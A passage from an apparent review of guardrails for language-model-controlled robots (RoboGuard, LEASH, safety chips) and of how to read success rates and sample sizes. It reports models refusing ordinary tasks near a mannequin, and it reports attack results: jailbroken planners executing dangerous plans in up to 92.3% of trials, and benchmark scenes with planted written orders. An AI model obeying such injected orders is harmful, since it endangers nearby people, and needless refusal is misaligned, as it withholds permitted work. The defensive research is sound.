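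| | Room rules: tasks completed | Room rules: runs without a violation | Object rules: tasks completed | Object rules: runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

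When the formulas were correct, enforcing the rules barely reduced the number of tasks the robot completed. Mistranslated formulas caused more problems, letting some violations through and preventing the robot from finishing some tasks.

The researchers then ran two tasks twice each on Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten rules. If they tried every number of rules from one to ten, they did about 40 runs per method. The robot completed 98% of its tasks both with the chip and with the rules in the prompt, but it followed every rule in 100% of runs with the chip and 34% without it. Yang and colleagues assumed that the formulas were correct and that the robot had no mechanical failures, so this result mainly confirms that the monitor works. Current models would probably follow rules in a prompt better than GPT-4 did.

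The safety chip needs someone to write rules for each setting, whereas RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, needs only a few general ones. The experiments used three: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. The robot builds a map of regions and objects as it explores, and RoboGuard's trusted language model applies the rules to that map. If a person appears in one region, for example, the model might forbid the robot to drive there. The trusted model isn't given the user's request, so a manipulative request can't influence how it applies the rules.

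An automaton then checks the robot's plan against these rules. The published algorithm either accepts the whole plan or falls back on the safety rules alone, so if one step is forbidden, it apparently discards the harmless steps too.

The researchers tested 70 harmful requests, made up of seven kinds of dangerous behaviour in ten wordings each. They tried each request on three kinds of randomised map, giving 210 trials for each way of asking. When they asked plainly, the GPT-4o planner usually refused, and dangerous plans went ahead in 1.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 0.2% with it. Under deliberate attack, dangerous plans went ahead in up to 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal workings succeeded in about 5% of trials.

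The failures happened when the trusted model left out a rule that the scene required. It did this less often when it reasoned step by step before writing the formulas. In one set of trials, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time with this reasoning and 12.8% without it.

The researchers tried 35 harmful requests on a Jackal, a four-wheeled robot. Under attack, the robot carried out all of them without RoboGuard and none with it. It also completed all ten safe tasks it was given, both with and without RoboGuard. These tasks are a weak test of how often RoboGuard would block useful work, because they involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, which rarely brings a robot close to breaking a rule.

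In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) separately measured the effects of verifying a plan before execution and enforcing rules during it, though they tested software agents that handle airline bookings rather than robots. With GPT-5.4-mini on 50 tasks, adding plan verification reduced rule violations only from 13 to 10. Adding enforcement to the otherwise complete system reduced them from 12 to 0 and raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 50% to 60%.

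### LEASH: gates that judge instead of prove

A robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still drop a phone into a bowl of water. Writing a formula for every such hazard would be impractical, so *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relies on the judgement of Jev, a decision model that takes camera images and returns a safety score between 0 and 1 without writing any text. Jev scores the user's request at the task gate, each proposed movement at the action gate, and pouring or opening the gripper at the commit gate, just before they happen. A score above the gate's threshold counts as approval, but it does not prove that the request or action is safe. LEASH gives Jev and the language model that plans the actions the same 13 safety rules in plain English.

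Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on RoboRisk, their benchmark of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks for a robot arm. Some requests are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others require a safer route, such as carrying a cup around a laptop. In the remaining tasks, a hand or a pet gets in the way, a written message in the scene contains new orders for the robot, or the robot has to remember something, such as an allergy. "Harm" includes dangerous situations that cause no damage, such as carrying milk over a power strip. Refusing a harmful request counts as a safe success.

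The study covered six current models, four in simulation and five on a physical arm. Each simulated task had three runs and each physical task had one. The table shows the results without and with LEASH:

| | Simulation: harm | Simulation: safe success | Physical arm: harm, out of 13 | Physical arm: safe success, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 79.0% → 80.8% | 2 → 0 | 9 → 11 |
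| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% | 5 → 0 | 6 → 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% | 2 → 0 | 8 → 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 → 0 | 7 → 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 → 5 | 3 → 7 |

Harm fell for every model with LEASH, but the gates may not account for most of the drop. The planning models tested without LEASH had neither the gates nor the 13 safety rules. In simulation, Jev's task gate blocked only about half of the harmful requests, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest. A test with the rules but no gates would show how much the gates add, but Zhu and colleagues didn't run one because they judged a full ablation too expensive.

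The overall success rates don't show that LEASH also left some tasks unfinished. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose mainly because it refused more harmful requests. On the tasks that call for a safer route, LEASH reduced Astra's harmful runs from 20 to 0 out of 63, but safe completions rose only from 36 to 38, so most of the runs that would have caused harm ended with the task unfinished. On the memory tasks, Astra caused no harm even without LEASH, and with LEASH its safe successes fell from 30 to 22 out of 45.

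A more accurate reviewer can reduce this drawback. With GPT-6 Luna operating the gates instead of Jev, Astra safely completed 55 of the 63 runs that required a safer route, again without harm. But Luna takes about 12 seconds per review, compared with at most 2 for Jev, and a task can need ten or more reviews.

Over 99.9% of the actions that Jev's action and commit gates approved for Astra and Sol were safe. We don't know how many of the rejected actions would have been harmless, because the robot never carried them out.

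### Sensors, delays and contact

Physical trials expose problems that a simulation can leave out, such as poor sensor data. Jev's task gate judged about 81% of requests correctly in simulation, but on the physical arm it judged 73% correctly with Astra and 67% with Sol. Zhu and colleagues suspect that poorer camera images caused the drop, although the physical test had too few tasks to measure the difference well.

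Even physical trials can make sensing easier than it would be in a warehouse. Ten cameras around the laboratory tracked Hafez and colleagues' model car. According to *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), one recent filter for humanoid robots assumes that the shape of the surroundings is already known, and another gets obstacle positions from a headset instead of the robot's own sensors. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that with onboard sensors, each new observation can suddenly shrink the region that the filter classifies as safe. A robot could then be outside that region without having made an error.

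Delay matters because the robot and its surroundings keep moving. At 0.5 metres per second, a robot travels about 33 centimetres between GPT-4o's fastest updates, and a metre during a two-second review by Jev. LEASH reviews each movement before it starts, but a hand may enter the path afterwards. The commit gate checks only pouring and opening the gripper.

In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) tried to account for both problems in a system with a four-legged robot and a small car that has no camera. A vision-language model describes what the four-legged robot sees, and a program converts the description into obstacles for both robots. The program enlarges the obstacles to allow for position errors, perception errors and communication delays. The system rejects data or commands that are too old, and a robot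 holds its position or stops if any check fails.

Contact is also hard to simulate. In some of RoboRisk's simulated scenes, a hidden joint fixed the object to the gripper, so the robot couldn't drop it by accident. When Grok 4.7 controlled the physical arm, the arm hit the tabletop and the robot's wrist camera. GPT-6 Luna moved the arm so unpredictably in early tests that Zhu and colleagues excluded it from the physical trials. The gates check whether a proposed movement makes sense in the scene, and they can miss a model's poor control of the arm. A reachability filter might prevent some of these collisions, but it wouldn't flag putting a phone in water as unsafe.

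In simulation without LEASH, GPT-6 Astra safely moved a sharp or heavy object around a person's arm in 16 of 18 runs and safely handed over a sharp tool in 14 of 18. On the physical robot arm, Astra, Sol, Gemini and Claude never completed either kind of task, with or without LEASH. These are the two tasks missing from their scores of 11 out of 13. A mannequin stood in for the person, and when the researchers replaced its arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started work at once. This caution prevents harm, but a robot that refuses to work near people would be of little use in a busy warehouse.

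With LEASH, those four models had no harmful runs in 52 runs on the physical arm. This is encouraging but can't rule out rare failures. For a single model, 13 clean runs are compatible with a harm rate of up to about 20%. Even if one run in a thousand were harmful, all 52 runs would be clean about 95% of the time. At that rate, a robot that makes 200 trips a day would cause harm about every five days. Repeating the same 13 tasks would help only partly, because a rare accident may come from a situation that nobody thought to test.

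## Baselines, denominators and sample sizes: reading a gain in success rate

Many of the results so far are reported as "success rose from A% to B%". To judge such a claim, we need to know what happened in the trials, what the researchers compared their system with, how many attempts each system had, and whether there were enough trials to show a difference.

### Sorting the outcomes

Suppose two warehouse robots each get the same 100 requests. They should refuse ten of these, because no robot could carry them out safely. The results, which are invented, are:

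| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success: finished the task and broke no safety rule | 68 | 52 |
| Finished the task but broke a safety rule | 2 | 18 |
| Safe refusal: turned down a request it should refuse | 10 | 2 |
| Failure without harm: didn't finish, broke no safety rule | 19 | 12 |
| Didn't finish and broke a safety rule | 1 | 16 |

Robots A and B each finished 70 of 100 tasks, a success rate of 70%, but A broke a safety rule in 3 runs and B in 34. Safe refusals need their own row because A's ten correct refusals would otherwise look like failures. Refusals of harmless requests belong in the fourth row.

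A robot can complete its task and still break a safety rule. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks recordings of simulated robots against temporal-logic safety rules. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that, in this benchmark, systems with success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of runs. On another set of tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule.

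Some papers report safety only for the plans that work. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) defines "safety precision" as the probability that a feasible plan is also safe. Applied to finished tasks, the same measure gives robot B 52 out of 70, or 74%, but it leaves out the 16 runs in which B broke a rule and never finished. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which reports success and safety together, found that a considerable share of failed runs also violated safety.

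Adding a verifier can also increase both successes and mistakes. In *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026), a language model was given 32 software-verification tasks. When it also received the raw output of a model checker, its correct verdicts rose from an average of 12.7 to 22, but its incorrect ones rose from 1 to 7. The share of its verdicts that were wrong therefore rose from about one in 14 to about one in four. Some of the model checker's counterexamples did not reproduce when the program ran.

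### Finding the denominator

Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *ControlHarbor*, gave three Claude models an hour per session to write controllers for simulated machines, including walking robots. On three of the tasks, the controller had to cover a set distance and earn at least 90% of the score of a controller trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). At least one session succeeded on each of these tasks, but only 7 of the 27 sessions succeeded overall. The success rate is therefore 100% per task but 26% per session, and an engineer who plans to run one session should expect about a 26% chance of success.

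Trials can also drop out of the denominator. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot control, excludes any episode that still exceeds the output limit after retries with higher limits. If 60 of 100 episodes succeed and 20 are excluded, the reported rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The rate for all 100 could be from 60% to 80%, depending on how the excluded episodes would have ended.

Averages over categories need similar care. Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, reports 98.7% for a new planner on 134 household tasks, compared with 98.3% for an earlier one. If every task counted equally, the 0.4-point difference would be about half a task. But the figures match the plain averages of the scores on six task types, so a type with few tasks counts as much as one with many. Each planner scored below 100% on two types. With an average of about 22 tasks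 per type, one failure in each of those two types would account for almost all of a planner's shortfall, so the two planners may well have failed the same number of tasks.

### What each baseline isolates

| Baseline | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The language model alone | The combined effect of everything the researchers added |
| The language model with code tools | What the formal tool adds to ordinary programming and testing |
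| The solver with hand-written specifications | How much success the system loses in translation |
| A classical planner with the same information | Whether the task needs a language model |
| The same verifier with fresh attempts | Whether the content of the feedback helps |

Suppose a language model solves 30% of tasks alone, 55% with code tools, and 75% when it writes specifications for a solver. With hand-written specifications, the solver reaches 90%. A paper with only the first baseline would report a gain of 45 points. The other baselines show that a code interpreter could have provided 25 of those points and that the formal tool added 20. They also show that errors in translating tasks into specifications account for another 15 points, and that the solver fails on the last 10% of tasks even with hand-written specifications.

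*OrbitTAMP* (2026), which turns commands into spacecraft manoeuvres, includes the hand-written baseline. It gives the correct specification directly to the planner and treats the result as an upper bound for the full system. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the translator, the full system came close to that bound, so a better translator could improve its result only slightly.

A classical planner may have an advantage that the headline comparison doesn't show. In *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026), the planner gets the same map of the scene as the language model, but its designers also built in knowledge of how the task is structured. It would therefore be impressive for the language model to beat that planner, and we would learn little about the model if it lost.

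Part of a gain credited to a language model may come from human input. The rule lists that Arya and colleagues tested on random grids use a vocabulary written by people, with terms such as "risky". They also trained decision trees, a simple kind of learned controller, with and without this vocabulary. Trees without it passed verification on 1.2% of new grids, trees with it on 57.7%, and the language model's rule lists on 91.3%. More than half of the rule lists' advantage over the trees without it therefore came from the vocabulary.

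### Counting attempts

Let p be the probability that one attempt is correct. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. A perfect verifier accepts the first correct attempt and rejects everything else, so the success rate is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.4, the chance that at least one of k = 3 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, or 78%. A system that makes three attempts can therefore nearly double its success rate without a better model or useful feedback.

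The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model solves half of the tasks with probability 0.75 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.05. The average is still 0.4, but extra attempts help less because the hard tasks keep failing. An imperfect checker makes this worse. The last two columns below show what happens if the checker accepts every correct answer and also one wrong answer in ten:

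| Attempts allowed | Equal tasks, perfect verifier: solved | Mixed tasks, perfect verifier: solved | Mixed tasks, imperfect checker: solved | Mixed tasks, imperfect checker: wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 70.1% | 62.0% | 27.5% |

Errors accumulate as the number of attempts grows, as with Bayat and colleagues' checker agent. Easy tasks soon end with a correct answer, so most later attempts are wrong answers on hard tasks. Suppose that each wrong answer cancels the value of three correct ones. The net value per 100 tasks is then 22 with one attempt, about 13 with three and −21 with ten.

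Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programming tasks. They accepted any program that passed a short set of tests, then used a much longer set to check which accepted programs were correct. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero.

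Tasks in robot trials also vary in difficulty. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a two-armed robot directly. It passed three of six memory tasks on the first attempt, and still three when allowed up to three attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 0.5 chance of success, it would be expected to pass about five tasks within three attempts.

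This is why researchers should test feedback against fresh attempts with the same budget. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, did this for proofs in Lean, with four attempts for each method:

| What the model received | Qwen3.6-27B: solved, out of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B: solved, out of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the theorem and an instruction to prove it | 45 | 34 |
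| Its failed proof and a notice that the proof had failed | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof, the notice and Lean's error message | 40 | 12 |

If we compare the last two rows, the error message more than doubled the number of problems Qwen solved, but a fresh start did at least as well. Both models tended to copy their failed proofs, and DeepSeek did so in 61% of its attempts.

This changes how we should read the Lean experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which error messages raised the number of repaired proofs from 1 to 17 out of 26. It shows that error messages help a model repair a proof, but not that repairing is better than starting again. However, Li and Li used fairly small models and turned off Qwen's reasoning, so larger models might make better use of feedback.

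Methods given the same number of attempts can also use very different amounts of computation. In a longer test by Li and Li, a repair prompt for Qwen averaged about 9,100 tokens because it included the earlier failures, while a fresh prompt had 115. The gap can be even larger when the number of attempts also differs, as in *BarrierBench*, where the full system had up to 25 candidates per problem and the baseline had one. Qu's planner scored 88% before it began learning from its failures and about 98% after three or four rounds, so a fair comparison would give the other methods the same number of rounds.

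### How many trials are enough?

In the 2025 study by Bayat and colleagues, the checker agent raised the share of correct statements from 57% to 65%. To find out how many tasks it would take to detect such a gain, we can use a standard formula for the number needed in each arm, meaning the group of trials for one system:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. With p₁ = 0.57 and p₂ = 0.65, the square bracket is 0.245 + 0.228 = 0.473 and the squared difference is 0.0064, so each arm needs about 580 tasks, nearly ten times the 60 statements in the study. By the same formula, a gain from 20% to 80% needs only about seven tasks per arm, although the approximation is poor for such small samples.

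Robot trials are slow, so many papers report very few. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the 95% interval for every possible result of ten trials. Five successes are compatible with a true rate of 24% to 76%, and eight with 49% to 94%. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one robot controller succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. If every success rate was equally plausible before the trials, there is still an 11% chance that the second controller is better.

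Researchers can save trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but only with a test designed for this. Repeating an ordinary test after every trial makes a false "significant" gain more likely. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) provides a test that allows early stopping, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends it to graded scores, which give credit for partial progress. Graded scores can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a continuous score. Graded scores don't help with rare accidents, which researchers still have to count.

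For accidents, the usual result is zero. If the true violation rate is r, the chance of 60 clean runs in a row is (1 − r)^60. This equals 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

Sixty runs without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of nearly 5%. The upper limit on the rate after n clean runs is about 3/n, so a claim of fewer than one violation in a thousand needs about 3,000 clean runs.

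Wei and colleagues apply the same formula to their controllers. Each model could test its controller on five visible "seeds", numbers that fix the starting state and the random disturbances, before the final grading on hidden ones. A controller that passes all five could still have a failure rate of up to 45%. Passing all 40 hidden seeds used for the walking robots lowers that limit to 7.2%.

### Paired tests and related tasks

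The figure of 580 assumes that each system gets different tasks. If both systems attempt the same tasks, a paired test can detect the same gain with fewer of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, because some questions are hard for every model and taking the difference cancels out that shared difficulty.

For pass-or-fail results, only the tasks on which the two systems disagree affect the estimated gain. If d is the share of such tasks and δ is the gain, the number of tasks needed is about

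n ≈ 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ².

Suppose the new system solves 14% of tasks that the old one fails and fails 6% that the old one solves. Then d = 0.20, δ = 0.08 and n is about 240. If the two systems' results were unrelated, d would be 0.48 and the formula would again give 580.

Paraphrases cause the opposite problem, because they make a sample look larger than it is. Bayat and colleagues' full system, for example, was right on all three paraphrases for ten of the 20 rooms, on two for three, on one for three and on none for four. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats each room as a unit. With an average of 0.65, we would expect 1.95 correct answers per room, so the rooms differ from this by 1.05, 0.05, −0.95 and −1.95. Then

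standard error = √(10 × 1.05² + 3 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95² + 4 × 1.95²) / 60 ≈ 0.090.

If we treat the 60 statements as independent, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 60) ≈ 0.062. Accounting for clustering widens the 95% interval from about 53–77% to 47–83%, so the statements provide about as much information as 28 independent ones. Miller found a larger effect in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

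Repeated runs reduce the noise from a model that answers the same prompt differently each time, but they can't show how the model would do in a new room. Robot trials can also form clusters if they share an operator or a physical set-up, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

### Does the test measure the right thing?

Even a precisely measured success rate can mislead if the test uses the wrong tasks, because the choice of tasks can change how methods rank. OrbitTAMP tested a parser with hand-written rules alongside two small language models. On commands with the same structure as those used in development, the parser met the mission requirements 87% of the time, more often than either model. On commands with new structures, it met them 60% of the time, less often than either model.

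The mix of tasks matters as much as their wording. With GPT-4, AutoTAMP scored 9.5 points below the best simpler method in an easy house and 87.7 points above it in the maze with locked doors. For a user with nine easy tasks for every hard one, the average gain would be 0.9 × (−9.5) + 0.1 × 87.7, or about 0.2 points. Researchers who test mainly on mazes will report a much larger average gain than this user would get.

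Selective corrections to a test set can bias a score, as in Bayat and colleagues' translation benchmark. The definition of success can also bias it. If a language model writes a formula and success means satisfying that formula, a sound solver will score close to 100% however bad the translation is. Researchers therefore need to score the system against a reference it never saw. Even then, a system that scores well may do badly on things the researchers didn't measure. In *ControlHarbor*, all three controllers that met the distance and score targets for the simulated humanoid failed when Wei and colleagues weakened its motors.

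A success rate also depends on who judges success. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on physical robot arms and had GPT-6 Astra grade the recordings. Astra was also one of the nine, so a sample of human grades would make the comparison more convincing.

### The age of the model

A combined system's gain over a language model alone can shrink because the model improves. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 newly generated planning tasks to solve without tools and checked the plans with a sound validator.

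| Planner | Tasks solved, out of 360 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 |

The same classical planner would have appeared to add 59 percentage points to GPT-4.1's success rate and 8 to GPT-5's. Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is small enough to be chance. Gemini also solved 231 tasks with random strings in place of every meaningful name, so it wasn't relying only on familiar words.

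Robot control has improved even faster. *CaPtain* (2026) reports that the same control program scored 1.1 on the RoboDojo benchmark with GPT-5.5 and 29.0 with GPT-6 Astra. Leet and colleagues estimate that the best scores on their physical tasks doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The best models already average 45% to 48% on these tasks, so their scores can double only once more before they approach the 100% maximum. Those scores include credit for partial progress, and the models rarely finished a whole task within the 40-action limit.

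Late-2026 results without formal tools vary widely between tasks. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated arm and succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes (92.1%), compared with 60.8% for the best system on the public leaderboard. The simulator was paused during the model's reasoning, which typically took 14 seconds. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), current models failed every task in the main test, which was meant to resemble real physical work, and solved 18% to 35% of easier tasks with fixed arms.

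The Claude models in *ControlHarbor* could write and test programs, which makes them close to the baseline missing from Bayat and colleagues' experiment. On one humanoid task, which required speed as well as robustness to changes such as weaker motors, two of nine sessions produced a controller that passed, while a reinforcement-learning controller trained on varied physics failed. When the simulated robot had to withstand strong pushes, no session succeeded, but a reinforcement-learning controller did.

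A stronger direct baseline also makes a gain harder to detect. Suppose a system with a solver succeeds on 80% of tasks, and a better model raises the direct baseline from 20% to 75%. The gain falls from 60 percentage points to 5, and by the formula above, detecting it takes about 1,090 tasks per arm instead of 7.

The better baseline doesn't make a proof less useful, because the proof supports a different claim. If a directly written controller passes 300 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing by testing alone that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and even those would cover only conditions like the ones tested. A sound proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their own grader tests controllers in simulation and doesn't prove anything about them.

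### What a paper should report

- The number of trials with each outcome, including refusals, timeouts and any trials left out.
- What counts as one trial, what counts as success, and who or what judged it.
- Results for a current model with code tools and for the solver with hand-written specifications.
- The attempts, tokens and time that each system had, and a comparison with fresh attempts if the system uses feedback.
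- The result of every task for every system, with intervals that treat paraphrases of one task as a group.
- How the researchers chose the tasks, and how far these overlap with the examples in the prompt or training data.
- The exact model versions and the dates of the tests.
- For any proof, the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions it covers.
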